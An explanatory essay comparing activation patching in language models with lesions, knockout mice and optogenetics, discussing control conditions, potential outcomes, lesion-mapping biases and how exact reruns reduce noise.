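# Activation Patching Compared with Optogenetics, Lesions and Knockouts as Causal Experiments

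## What it means to intervene on a brain and on a network

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of an artificial neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding numbers with the saved ones. If the output changes, the overwritten part is involved in processing whatever differs between the two inputs. The technique belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained networks. Its other names include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

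Neuroscientists have asked the same kind of question about brains for much longer. They study patients who have lost part of the brain to injury or surgery, breed mice that lack a gene, and switch neurons off with drugs or light. In each case, one part of a working system is changed, and they look for a change in behaviour. In practice, nobody can run a brain twice from the same state, but a researcher can do an exact rerun of a network because it is a computer program. An exact rerun keeps the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), input and random numbers, and changes only the intervention.

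### Why recording is not enough

Observing a brain or a network is much easier than intervening on it, but observation alone doesn't establish which activity causes a behaviour. Scanners and electrodes show which brain areas become active during a task, and researchers can read every internal number in a network. But an area that is unusually active in patients with a tremor may be producing the tremor, compensating for it, or responding to something else that tends to accompany it. Stimulating the area could therefore make the tremor worse, make it better or do nothing, and a doctor couldn't predict which from the recording.

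Networks have the same problem. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that part of a network computes while processing an input. It can carry information that no later part of the network uses. A researcher might correctly find that an activation reliably tracks whether a text is in English or Italian, but be wrong to conclude that the network uses that activation to choose the next word.

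Researchers often measure how well a language model's activations predict recordings from a human brain, and take good prediction as a sign that the two work alike. The neuroscientist Mariya Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes a case where this inference was misleading. Models trained only on written text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. They could do this because their activations carried information about word length, and longer written words tend to have more of the speech sounds that the cortex tracks. When Toneva's group located and disrupted that information, the prediction of auditory cortex disappeared. The group had become suspicious only because the auditory cortex is already fairly well understood; in a less familiar region, the same correlation could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.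 Because the intervention was on the model, it explains where the prediction came from but not what the cortex does with word length.

### Four ways to intervene

The oldest tool is the lesion, permanent damage to a brain area. Experimenters choose the location in animals, but in patients it depends on illness, accident or surgery. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from an epileptic man known in the literature as H.M., who afterwards could no longer form lasting memories of new events. This showed, as no recording had, that forming such memories depends on tissue in that region. In both animals and patients, the rest of the brain has weeks or years to adjust to the damage.

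A knockout is an animal that researchers have bred or edited to lack a working copy of a gene. Knocking out a gene removes a molecule, usually from every cell that would have made it and from the beginning of life, whereas a lesion removes a piece of tissue. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, singles out a 2011 study in *Nature* in which mice without one subunit of a nicotinic receptor, a protein that nicotine acts on, took more nicotine than normal mice. This suggests that the intact subunit helps to limit intake. The site credits the study with setting the standard for following up genetic association studies, which look for gene variants that are more common in people with some trait. A knockout adds an intervention to the correlations that those studies find.

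Experimenters can silence neurons temporarily by injecting a drug such as muscimol, which quiets the neurons around the injection site for some hours. Optogenetics is faster and more selective. Researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light from an optical fibre to silence or excite them within milliseconds. The same mouse can perform a task with the light on in some trials and off in others, so it can serve as its own comparison in a way that an animal with a lesion cannot, although its state still varies slightly from trial to trial.

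Unlike optogenetics, lesions and knockouts, activation patching replaces a network component's activation with one that the same component computed on a different input. The closest network equivalent of a lesion is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, an average or some other uninformative value.

### Patching, step by step

A language model takes in a text and computes a score, or logit, for every word or word fragment that might come next. This computation is called a forward pass, and it runs through a stack of layers in a fixed order. In the usual design, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Later layers build on what earlier layers have computed, so a change partway through can affect only what comes after it.

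Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ask how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Their second prompt is "The Louvre is in", which has the same form and calls for "Paris". With the comparison run written out, the experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. This is the source run.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", change nothing, and note the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
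3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" once more. When the forward pass reaches the chosen component, say the MLP in layer 10, overwrite its output with the output saved in step 1, and let the later layers carry on from there. This is the destination run.
4. Compare the two scores with those from step 2.
5. Do the same for the next component, until every layer has had its turn.

In an invented example, "Rome" beats "Paris" by 6 points in the untouched Colosseum run. Patching the MLP of layer 3 reduces the lead to 5.8, so that component hardly matters to the difference between the landmarks. Patching layer 10 instead puts "Paris" 2 points ahead. The prompt is unchanged, so the value patched into layer 10 must have caused the model to place the Colosseum in Paris. Real results are usually less dramatic. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the output of a patched run typically falls between the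 outputs for the two untouched prompts.

The second prompt determines which fact the experiment tests. The activations in the Colosseum run reflect many facts at once, including that the text is in English, that it makes a factual statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component disturbs the output if the component matters to any of these. Patching from the Louvre prompt changes only the landmark. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead help find where the model represents the language. Patching between two prompts about the Colosseum, one ending in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", would help find the part that determines which attribute of the landmark to recall. A lesion cannot remove just the part of an area's activity that concerns one landmark and replace it with the activity that another landmark would have caused.

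Researchers can also swap the roles of the two prompts, and the two directions, noising and denoising, do not always find the same components.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Behind all four tools is a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write it with potential outcomes. Take one case, or unit, and give it the label $i$: a patient, a mouse on a particular trial, a prompt going through a model. Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome if the unit gets the intervention and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome if it does not. The effect of the intervention on that unit is

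$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Each unit either gets the intervention or does not, so one of its two possible outcomes is always missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live another four years on the standard treatment but would die after one year if she had a new kind of surgery. The effect of the surgery on Joyce is minus three years, but if she gets the standard treatment, only the four years can be observed.

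Under this definition, an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The lesion impaired memory" means that memory is worse in this brain with the lesion than in the same brain in some other condition, and the size of the effect depends on that other condition. In the Colosseum experiment, the alternative is the untouched run on the same prompt.

Holland did not conclude that causal knowledge is impossible. Researchers get around the missing number in two general ways, both of which require assumptions they cannot fully test.

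One way is to assume that some things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on believes they have seen both outcomes, dark before and light after. That belief depends on two assumptions. The first, temporal stability, is that the lamp's response does not depend on when one looks. If the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening, the experiment would prove much less. The second, causal transience, is that the earlier condition and measurement do not affect the later result. A neuroscientist who compares a mouse's light-on trials with its light-off trials relies on both assumptions, and they fail if the mouse gets tired or learns something from an earlier trial. Comparing two animals requires a different assumption, unit homogeneity, which is that both would have responded alike to the same treatment. Laboratories breed and house their mice as uniformly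 as they can to make this plausible, but mice that look alike may still respond differently.

The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. If chance decides which animals receive the lesion, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and the difference between their mean outcomes estimates

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],$$

the average effect over the population. This is the logic of the randomised trial. It answers a different question from the original one, however. If a lesion slowed half of the animals by a second and sped up the other half by a second, the average effect would be zero and would describe none of them. For someone who cares about one particular unit, Holland observes, the average may be irrelevant "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

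In the Colosseum example, the untouched run gives $Y_i(0)$ and the patched run gives $Y_i(1)$, for the same prompt and the same model, with everything before the patched component identical. The difference between them is a unit-level effect, meaning the intervention's effect on that single case. John Stuart Mill described this ideal in 1843 in his "method of difference", which compares two instances with "every circumstance in common save one". Holland regards this as almost an exact statement of what a causal effect is. Neuroscientists can only approximate the comparison through averages and assumptions, whereas a computer running a network can carry it out almost literally, so networks can seem to escape the fundamental problem of causal inference altogether.

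### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains. He lists six advantages of studying artificial networks, and says at the start that he does not know much about neuroscience.

Researchers have more access to an artificial network than to a brain. They can record every neuron's response to millions of stimuli, without noise, and return later to the same neurons, unchanged. Neuroscientists struggle to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not give the strength of each connection, whereas a network's file contains all the strengths. Image-recognition networks can also have far fewer distinct neurons to study, because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture.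 Olah puts the first stage of the human visual cortex at about 150 million neurons, and early vision in the image network InceptionV1, very broadly defined, at about 1,000.

The essay calls optogenetics a major advance because it lets neuroscientists temporarily shut neurons off or force them to fire, and points out that both operations are trivial in a network. It cites Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and Hilton and colleagues, who made a game-playing agent blind to one particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers can also edit individual connections, or start from random noise and search for the input that most excites a neuron. This search helps show whether a "dog head" neuron responds to the whole head or just to an ear.

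The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, other laboratories cannot examine it, and the original laboratory will soon lose it too, while Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars. The essay adds that no animal has to suffer for the experiment.

The exact rerun combines two entries on this list: neurons that do not change between measurements, and interventions that take almost no effort. Most of the other advantages make experiments easier, faster or more complete, but do not make any single comparison better controlled. Seven months later, in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a self-described rough note, Olah again singled out access to all the weights. By then he had also come to think the likeness between the two fields was deep, because he kept finding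 things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

In March 2026 Olah gave a keynote by video link to COSYNE, a large conference on computational and systems neuroscience. He asked the organisers not to post the recording, so this summary relies on an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to that account, he argued that language models are easier to study than the brain, and that if researchers cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. The attendee's own explanation is that researchers can freeze and reset a model, and can run far more experiments on it than on a mouse, with much better control. The attendee accepted these points but thought the talk misjudged its audience, many of whom want to understand brains in particular and not intelligent systems in general.

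In the same account, the attendee cites a less encouraging precedent from 2017, when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor. The attendee sums up their answer as no. As with a network, an experimenter can read every internal value of a simulated chip and restart it from the same state any number of times, so perfect access and perfect repetition are evidently not enough for understanding. They do remove some sources of error in causal experiments, such as a tired mouse or a control group that differed from the start. But a patched value may still put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and a result from one pair of prompts may not hold for another.

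## Building a control condition for patients and animals

Researchers use a control condition to estimate the missing potential outcome, such as how well a patient would remember without the stroke or how a mouse would behave with its gene intact. A matched control resembles the treated case in everything except the intervention, and the closer the match, the better the estimate. None of the biological tools has a perfect matched control, and any remaining difference could also explain the result.

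### Patients and the missing baseline

Hardly anyone takes a thorough memory test the week before a stroke, so researchers have no earlier score to compare with the one from after the injury. They usually compare patients with healthy people of similar age instead, as Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*. Suppose a patient recalls 6 words from a list of 15, and the healthy group averages 10. The stroke may have caused the four-word difference, but the patient may also have had a poor memory for lists all along. Averaging over many patients evens out such chance differences between individuals, but it doesn't remove systematic differences between people who have strokes and people who don't.

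*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), a guide for researchers who study patients, notes that stroke patients tend to be older and often have other illnesses. People who have had surgery for epilepsy have also had seizures, often for years, and seizures can themselves damage the brain. In principle, seizures could have caused H.M.'s memory loss, but it began abruptly after his operation, so the surgery is a much more likely cause.

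The delay before testing varies too. In the first days after a stroke, a patient may be drowsy, hurt from a fall, or more interested in seeing relatives than in doing a memory test. Researchers typically see patients days, weeks or years after the injury, when other parts of the brain may have taken over some of the lost function. Two patients with the same damage can get different scores because one had a month to recover and the other had three years.

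Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain make a better comparison in some respects, because they have also had a stroke and a hospital stay, and may be just as tired and on similar drugs. If damage to one area impairs picture naming but not face recognition, and damage elsewhere impairs neither, the naming problem is probably not a general effect of stroke.

However, naming may simply be the harder task, in which case a mild general impairment would affect it first. A double dissociation mostly rules out this explanation. Researchers find a second group, with damage to a different area, who have poor face recognition but normal naming. Task difficulty can't easily explain both patterns. But this reasoning still relies on lesions whose position nobody chose, which causes a separate problem when researchers try to locate a function precisely.

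### How strokes shift the apparent site of a function

Most strokes happen when a blocked artery kills the tissue it supplies, so the damage follows the blood supply rather than the borders between functional areas. The middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain, is involved far more often than the posterior one, and regions supplied by more than one artery usually survive. Even large samples leave gaps in coverage. *Lesion locations are associated with cognitive impairment after ischemic stroke* covers 522 young adults, but damage in the territories of the anterior and posterior cerebral arteries was too rare to map.

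To find the site of a function, researchers usually divide patients' brain scans into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they test whether patients with damage there are more likely to have a deficit in that function than patients without such damage. They report the position of the cluster of voxels that pass this statistical test as the critical site. This method treats damage at each voxel as independent of damage elsewhere, but one blocked artery can damage several voxels together.

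Suppose area A performs some function and needs all of its tissue to do so, while area B has no role in the function but lies beside the artery that feeds A. Of 100 stroke patients, 20 have damage to the front of A and to B, 20 have damage to the back of A and to B, and 60 have damage elsewhere. All 40 patients with damage to A have the deficit. Each voxel in A is intact in half of those 40, but B is damaged in all of them and in nobody else. An analysis that tests each voxel separately will therefore attribute the function to B. Increasing the sample to 1,000 patients in the same proportions will produce stronger statistical evidence for the same wrong answer.

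Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error in real strokes. They could not simply check published sites against the true ones, since lesion mapping is how people look for the true ones in the first place. So they combined real lesions, from scans of 581 patients at University College London Hospitals, with imaginary deficits:

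1. They chose one voxel and declared it the only place that mattered for an imaginary ability.
2. They labelled each patient as impaired if that patient's real lesion included the voxel, and as unimpaired otherwise.
3. They ran the standard voxel-by-voxel analysis on these labels, as if the labels had come from a real test.
4. They measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the cluster that the analysis found.

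They repeated this for 90,469 voxels. The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to place a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the arteries, with sites in the cortex shifting towards the white matter underneath or towards the path of the middle cerebral artery. If the collateral damage had been random, the errors would have pointed in all directions and cancelled out.

A single voxel is an unrealistically small site, so Mah and colleagues also tried whole Brodmann areas, the numbered divisions on a standard map of the cortex. In this version, a patient had a 90% chance of the deficit if the lesion covered at least a fifth of the area. The average error was 15.9 mm, and it varied more from place to place.

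They then applied the method to a real controversy over spatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of their surroundings. Some researchers had traced it to areas 39 and 44, others to the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge in a different lobe from either. When damage to 39 or 44 caused the imaginary deficit, the analysis put the centre of the critical region in the superior temporal gyrus. Researchers could therefore have got the superior temporal result even if that gyrus had nothing to do with neglect, though this does not prove that 39 and 44 are the right answer.

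The 15.7 mm is the displacement of the cluster's centre. In the single-voxel simulations, the cluster always contained the true voxel, so a researcher who reported the whole cluster would have been correct but imprecise. With larger sites, reporting the whole cluster is no longer safe, because the strongest association can lie entirely outside the critical area, as in the example of A and B.

Mah and colleagues recommend analysing each patient's whole pattern of damage at once. They trained a classifier to predict the neglect-like deficit from all 90,469 voxels. Among patients it had not seen, it correctly identified about 80% of those with the deficit and 97% of those without, and the voxels it weighted most heavily lay in the two true areas. Some critics took this as a method for studying networks of areas. Nachev (2014), in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, replied that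 anyone who draws anatomical conclusions from strokes needs it, even to find a single site, because the shape of the lesions complicates the analysis however simply the brain is organised.

Analysing patterns works only if the lesions differ enough. If A and B are always damaged together, no statistical method can separate them, and *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* makes this point about both standard and Bayesian methods. Grouping voxels by the arteries that supply them is a more modest remedy. *Evaluating the granularity and statistical structure of lesions and behaviour* studied people with language problems after a stroke and found that this grouping reduced the displacement compared with single voxels or standard anatomical areas, but did not remove it.

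### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping to explain this, based on the idea that the scattered sites all belong or connect to one network. Researchers look up each patient's lesion in a connectome, here a table of how strongly activity in every pair of brain regions rises and falls together in about a thousand healthy people. They then look for regions to which most of the patients' lesions connect.

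The trouble, according to van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, is that all these steps amount to adding up rows of a single table:

$$\text{map} = \sum_{s} \mathbf{m}_s\, C.$$

Here $C$ is the connectome, with one row for each region, and $\mathbf{m}_s$ marks the region or regions damaged in patient $s$. Multiplying the two picks out the matching rows of $C$. If the lesions are scattered across the brain, the sum over patients comes close to the sum of all the rows, which reflects only how well connected each region is to the rest. Similarly, if one stopped a few dozen people in a small town and added up the lists of whom they knew, the best-connected residents would appear most often whether the people were stopped outside the church or the pub.

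Van den Heuvel's group found that published lesion network maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and vertigo looked much alike. They took lesions from people with a disrupted sense of agency and moved them to random places a thousand times. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. Of 78 maps for which the group had the lesions, 70 did not differ significantly from what random lesions would produce. More than 200 studies have used or discussed lesion network mapping, and at least seven clinical trials rely on it to choose where to stimulate patients' brains.

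Supporters reply that they already knew about the overlap and control for it. Boes told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, January 2026) that his group uses well-matched comparison patients who lack the symptom but whose maps contain the same non-specific pattern. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps are specific to particular conditions. Van den Heuvel was not persuaded that more tests can fix a method that draws every map from one connectome.

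The best evidence so far that some maps are real comes from Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each patient's lesion to random positions 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the overall overlap between lesions, and kept only the parts of the real map that stood out from the random ones. Parts of the maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering passed this test, and they were in plausible places, such as the visual cortex for visual deficits. Nothing remained for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from unrelated conditions, or for synthetic lesions, although all three had shown overlap that looked convincing before the test. The migraine group had only 11 patients, so its negative result is weak evidence that no migraine network exists.

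These results are hard to reconcile with the 70 failures out of 78, especially because Cui and colleagues took several of their datasets from van den Heuvel's group. The two groups placed their random lesions differently, and the dispute is now largely about which random lesions make a fair control. Both sides accept that the similarity of unadjusted maps proves little. A recent depression study, *Heterogeneous Negative Gray Matter Volume Deviations Converge on a Shared Depression Circuit*, explicitly declines to treat such similarity as evidence and instead tests its map against randomly placed atrophy.

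Even a map that passes such a test is built from correlations in healthy people, so it cannot establish which part of the network causes the symptom, or whether a doctor should excite that part or quiet it. *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi et al., 2026) therefore proposes using the maps to pick candidates, then intervening on them in animals before doing so in patients.

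### Sham operations and lesions at another site

Experimenters can test the same animal before and after a lesion, which gives them the baseline that patients lack. The baseline alone doesn't isolate the lesion's effect, because by the second test the animal is also older, has had more practice and has been through an operation.

A sham control accounts for most of this. The sham animal gets the same anaesthetic, hole in the skull, needle or electrode, and recovery period, but the experimenter omits the step that destroys the tissue. If the lesion comes from a toxin, the sham animal gets an injection of harmless salt solution instead. If it comes from an electric current, the experimenter inserts the electrode but leaves the current off. Animals should be assigned to the two treatments at random, for the reasons Holland gives for randomised experiments.

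Sham surgery can itself damage the brain. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning*, developed a way to make small lesions by passing current between two electrodes of an implanted array. In pigs, one minute of current left a cone of damaged tissue 3.5 mm wide at the surface and about 2 mm deep. When they inserted and removed the array without any current, they found small bleeds and scattered dead neurons, but no comparable region of dead tissue. If they had compared lesioned pigs only with untouched ones, they would have attributed the bleeds to the current too. For this comparison they examined tissue, not behaviour, so it doesn't establish whether the bleeds alone would have affected an animal's behaviour.

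Sham surgery leaves one obvious difference, which is that the lesioned animal has lost brain tissue and the sham animal has lost very little. Losing tissue anywhere might make an animal slower or less willing to work for food. To rule this out, experimenters make a lesion of similar size at another site. Size matters here because larger lesions of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, cause worse impairments in a number of tasks, according to Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), who reviewed such experiments in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*

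Their review includes a good example of what a second site can add. Cooling a brain area quiets it temporarily. In carnivores, cooling the anterior auditory field severely impaired their ability to tell apart sounds that vary over time, but not to locate sounds. Cooling the posterior auditory field produced the opposite pattern. If cooling had merely made the animals uncomfortable or inattentive, they should have done worse on both tasks in both conditions. This is another double dissociation, but here the experimenters chose the two sites instead of waiting for patients with suitable strokes.

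Some differences remain even with both controls. Removing tissue by suction can cut nerve fibres that only pass through the area, and a lesion at another site cuts different fibres. Certain toxins kill the neurons and spare the fibres, but it is hard to tell exactly how far the toxin has spread. The brain also has time to adjust while the animal recovers, a problem that temporary silencing mostly avoids.

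### Knockout mice and their littermates

The natural comparison for a mouse without a gene is a brother or sister that has it. Breeders mate two mice that each carry one working copy and one disabled copy. On average, a quarter of the pups inherit no working copy and a quarter inherit two. These littermates have the same parents, are the same age, developed in the same womb, and usually grow up in the same cage. A mouse of the same strain from a supplier shares few of these things, so a difference between it and the knockout might come from maternal care or the stress of transport rather than the missing gene.

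Comparing knockout mice with their littermates still does not isolate what the gene does in the adult brain. Sullivan (2016), a philosopher of neuroscience, argues in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress* that the gene's absence during development may have changed the animal's anatomy, chemistry and behaviour in ways nobody has looked for, in addition to any compensation by other genes. In her view, this is why researchers tend to claim only that a gene "plays some role" in a behaviour.

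The mice in the nicotine study lacked a receptor subunit and took more nicotine than normal. Without the subunit, an adult brain may fail to register that it has had enough. Or the reward circuits may have developed differently without it, making nicotine more attractive from the start. Comparing the knockouts with normal littermates gives the same result in both cases. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by disabling the gene only in adulthood, or by giving adult knockouts a working copy and checking whether their intake falls to normal.

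Neighbouring genes are a less obvious problem. Before precise gene editing became common, laboratories usually disabled the gene in stem cells from one mouse strain, often one called 129. They then bred the resulting animals for many generations with another strain, such as Black 6. In each generation, paired chromosomes swap segments, and Black 6 DNA gradually replaces the 129 DNA. The 129 DNA around the disabled gene is the last to be replaced, because the breeder has to keep choosing pups that carry that gene.

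Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome in morgans, where one morgan is the length in which they expect one swap per generation. The chance that no swap has occurred within a distance $x$ of the gene after $t$ generations is about $e^{-tx}$, so the average length of 129 DNA left on each side is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-tx}\,dx = \frac{1}{t}\ \text{morgans}.$$

After ten generations, that is a tenth of a morgan on each side, or a fifth in total. The mouse genome is roughly 15 morgans long and has a little over 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the leftover stretch would typically contain nearly 300 of them. Many will be identical in the two strains, but a single gene that differs and affects the behaviour is enough to mislead the experimenter.

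Littermate controls don't remove the effect of neighbouring genes from the 129 strain. A pup with two disabled copies of the gene has 129 neighbours around both of them, while its normal sibling has Black 6 neighbours, so the comparison is between two stretches of chromosome rather than two versions of a single gene. A better control would be a mouse with a working gene and the same 129 neighbours. Editing the gene directly in Black 6 mice avoids the foreign stretch, but researchers must then check that the editing tool has not also cut the DNA somewhere else.

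### Light, heat and the light-sensitive protein

When a mouse serves as its own control, it has the same genes, neurons, surgical scars and light-sensitive protein on light-on and light-off trials.

Besides activating the protein, the light warms the brain tissue, and temperature affects how neurons fire. Slonina and colleagues say that optogenetic experiments need a control for heat. They also note that the animal may see the laser. Light can leak out through the skull or the fibre's connector, and a mouse that notices a flash may hesitate or learn to treat flashes as a signal. Many laboratories therefore shine a similar light outside the head on every trial, so that seeing a flash doesn't tell the animal whether the laser is on.

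The standard control for these effects is a second group of animals without the light-sensitive protein. They get the same surgery, fibre and light, and usually an injection of the same kind of virus, but theirs makes the neurons produce only a harmless fluorescent marker. Any effect of the light in these animals must come from something other than the protein.

The two groups and two light conditions give four averages. Write $\bar{Y}$ for the average score, with $P$ for animals that have the protein and $N$ for those without. The estimated effect of silencing is

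$$(\bar{Y}_{P,\text{on}} - \bar{Y}_{P,\text{off}}) - (\bar{Y}_{N,\text{on}} - \bar{Y}_{N,\text{off}}).$$

Suppose mice with the protein get 85% of trials right with the light off and 65% with it on, while mice without the protein get 84% and 78%. The light lowers accuracy by 20 points in the first group and 6 in the second. Those 6 points are presumably due to heat or distraction, so silencing accounts for the other 14 points in the first group. A paper that reported only the first group would have overstated the effect by almost half. The subtraction is valid only if heat and distraction have the same effect in both groups, which may not be true, because warming a neuron that the protein has already silenced probably does less than warming an active one.

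The protein can have side effects. Neurons that make too much of it may become unhealthy, and some versions shift the balance of charged particles across the cell membrane, so that a neuron behaves abnormally for a while after the light goes off. Steady side effects occur on both light-on and light-off trials, so they cancel out when the trials are compared within an animal, but the experimenter is then measuring the effect of silencing in a slightly abnormal brain. Comparing the two groups with the light off is a partial check. In the example, the results of 85% and 84% give no sign that the protein impaired the mice.

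### Interleaved trials

Experimenters usually mix light-on and light-off trials at random within a session. If they ran all the light-off trials in the morning and all the light-on trials in the afternoon, the mouse might do worse in the afternoon simply because it had drunk enough water and no longer cared about the reward.

Interleaving light-on and light-off trials is the closest biology comes to a rerun. Adjacent trials may be only seconds apart, with the same animal, the same neurons and almost the same history. Comparisons between patients, or between a knockout and its sibling, are far less closely matched. What Holland calls temporal stability is also far more plausible over ten seconds than over the weeks between tests before and after a lesion.

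Light-on and light-off trials in the same mouse still differ in more than the light. The mouse's attention drifts, and it may be grooming or half asleep when one trial starts and alert for the next. It gets less thirsty as the session goes on, and it may still be learning the task. Random ordering stops these changes from consistently favouring either condition, so over many trials they add more scatter than bias. The experimenter can estimate the light's average effect well, but cannot observe what the mouse would have done on any given light-on trial if the light had been off.

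Carry-over from one trial to the next is harder to deal with because the intervention can cause it. If silencing makes the mouse choose wrongly and miss its water, the mouse may switch sides on the next trial, when the light is off. The light has then changed the control trial too, and causal transience fails. Strict alternation would make this worse, because every light-off trial would follow a light-on trial. With random ordering, experimenters can compare light-off trials that follow a light-on trial with those that follow another light-off trial, and a difference suggests carry-over. They can also leave longer gaps between trials or run some sessions without light.

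How the experimenter rewards silenced trials also matters. If correct responses are rewarded as usual, the mouse gets feedback and may learn to solve the task in another way, perhaps with another part of its brain. Slonina and colleagues describe the alternatives of rewarding every silenced trial, none of them, or a random share. These give the mouse less to learn from, but if it can tell which trials are silenced, for example by seeing the laser, it may learn that its choice makes no difference on those trials and stop trying. Its performance would then drop for a reason that had little to do with the silenced neurons.

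Each control matches some things and leaves others unmatched:

| Tool | Control | What is matched | What is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions in patients | Healthy people of similar age | Age, and sometimes education | Ability before the injury, other illnesses, general effects of a stroke |
| Lesions in patients | Patients with damage elsewhere | Having had a stroke, hospital care | Ability before the injury, recovery time, extra damage along the same artery |
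| Lesions in animals | Sham operation | Anaesthetic, surgery, handling, time | Loss of tissue as such, damage to passing fibres, adjustment after the loss |
| Lesions in animals | Similar-sized lesion at another site | Surgery and general effects of losing tissue | Which passing fibres are cut, how the brain adjusts |
| Knockouts | Littermates with the working gene | Parents, womb, age, housing, most other genes on average | Development without the gene, neighbouring genes from another strain |
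| Optogenetics | Interleaved light-off trials in the same animal | Genes, neurons, surgery, steady side effects of the protein | Heat, visible light, attention, carry-over between trials |
| Optogenetics | Animals without the light-sensitive protein | Surgery, heat, visible light | Side effects of the protein, differences between individual animals |

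## Using an exact rerun as the control in a network

A network can be run twice in the same state, whereas a mouse is never in quite the same state twice, even with interleaved trials. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes the patched run in activation patching as identical to the untouched one except at the component whose activation the researcher replaces. Any difference in the output must therefore come from that replacement.

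### The effect on one input

In the invented Colosseum experiment, "Rome" led "Paris" by 6 points in the unpatched run and trailed it by 2 after the patch in layer 10. The effect of the patch on that prompt is therefore −8 points, with no error bar needed because both numbers are known.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the same point formally. A fixed prompt and intervention determine every activation and the output, and randomness arises only when the researcher samples prompts or interventions.

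An exact effect for each prompt is useful even to someone who mainly wants the average. If a lesion slowed half the animals and sped up the other half, an experimenter comparing lesioned and control groups couldn't tell which animals belonged to which half. With prompts instead of animals, the researcher would know each one's effect and could look for what the prompts in each half had in common.

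However, the −8 applies to only one prompt. "The Colosseum is located in" is a different unit, and the same patch might change its result by −5 points or not at all. Researchers usually want to know about a whole class of prompts, so they average over a sample, and that average does need an error bar.

### How much noise a rerun removes

Here is an invented example of how the error bar depends on the control. An experimenter wants to know the average effect of some intervention on a test score. Three things vary, and each has a standard deviation:

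- Individuals differ in their normal scores, with a spread of 10.
- The same individual's score changes from trial to trial, with a spread of 6.
- The intervention affects some individuals more than others, and the true effects have a spread of 4.

Suppose first that the experimenter treats one group of 8 animals and compares it with another group of 8. Variances (squared spreads) add up, so each untreated score has a variance of 100 + 36. Each treated score has a further 16, if an animal's response to the treatment is unrelated to its normal score. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

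$$\sqrt{\frac{(100+36)+(100+36+16)}{8}} = 6.0.$$

If the experimenter instead tests 8 animals once in each condition and subtracts, each animal's normal score cancels out. The trial noise does not, because the two trials each have their own:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 36+16}{8}} \approx 3.3.$$

With 8 prompts and exact reruns there is no trial noise either:

$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{8}} \approx 1.4.$$

If the true average effect were 5 points, the experimenter with two separate groups would probably miss it, while the researcher with exact reruns would probably find it. The other designs can reach the same precision, but they need more animals:

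| Control | Standard error with n = 8 | Units needed for a standard error of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group | 6.0 | 144 in each group |
| The same animal, one trial per condition | 3.3 | 44 |
| An exact rerun | 1.4 | 8 |

One trial per condition understates the precision of a mouse experiment, since a mouse can easily do 50, and averaging over those would reduce the standard error to about 1.5. A well-run experiment with interleaved trials can therefore estimate an average effect nearly as precisely as one with exact reruns. But more trials don't remove carry-over from one trial to the next, and they don't show what the mouse would have done on any particular trial under the other condition.

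The remaining standard error of 1.4 reflects only which prompts the researcher sampled, since another 8 would have had somewhat different effects. If these 8 were the only prompts of interest, the standard error would be zero. It also doesn't include variation between networks, because every prompt went through the same one.

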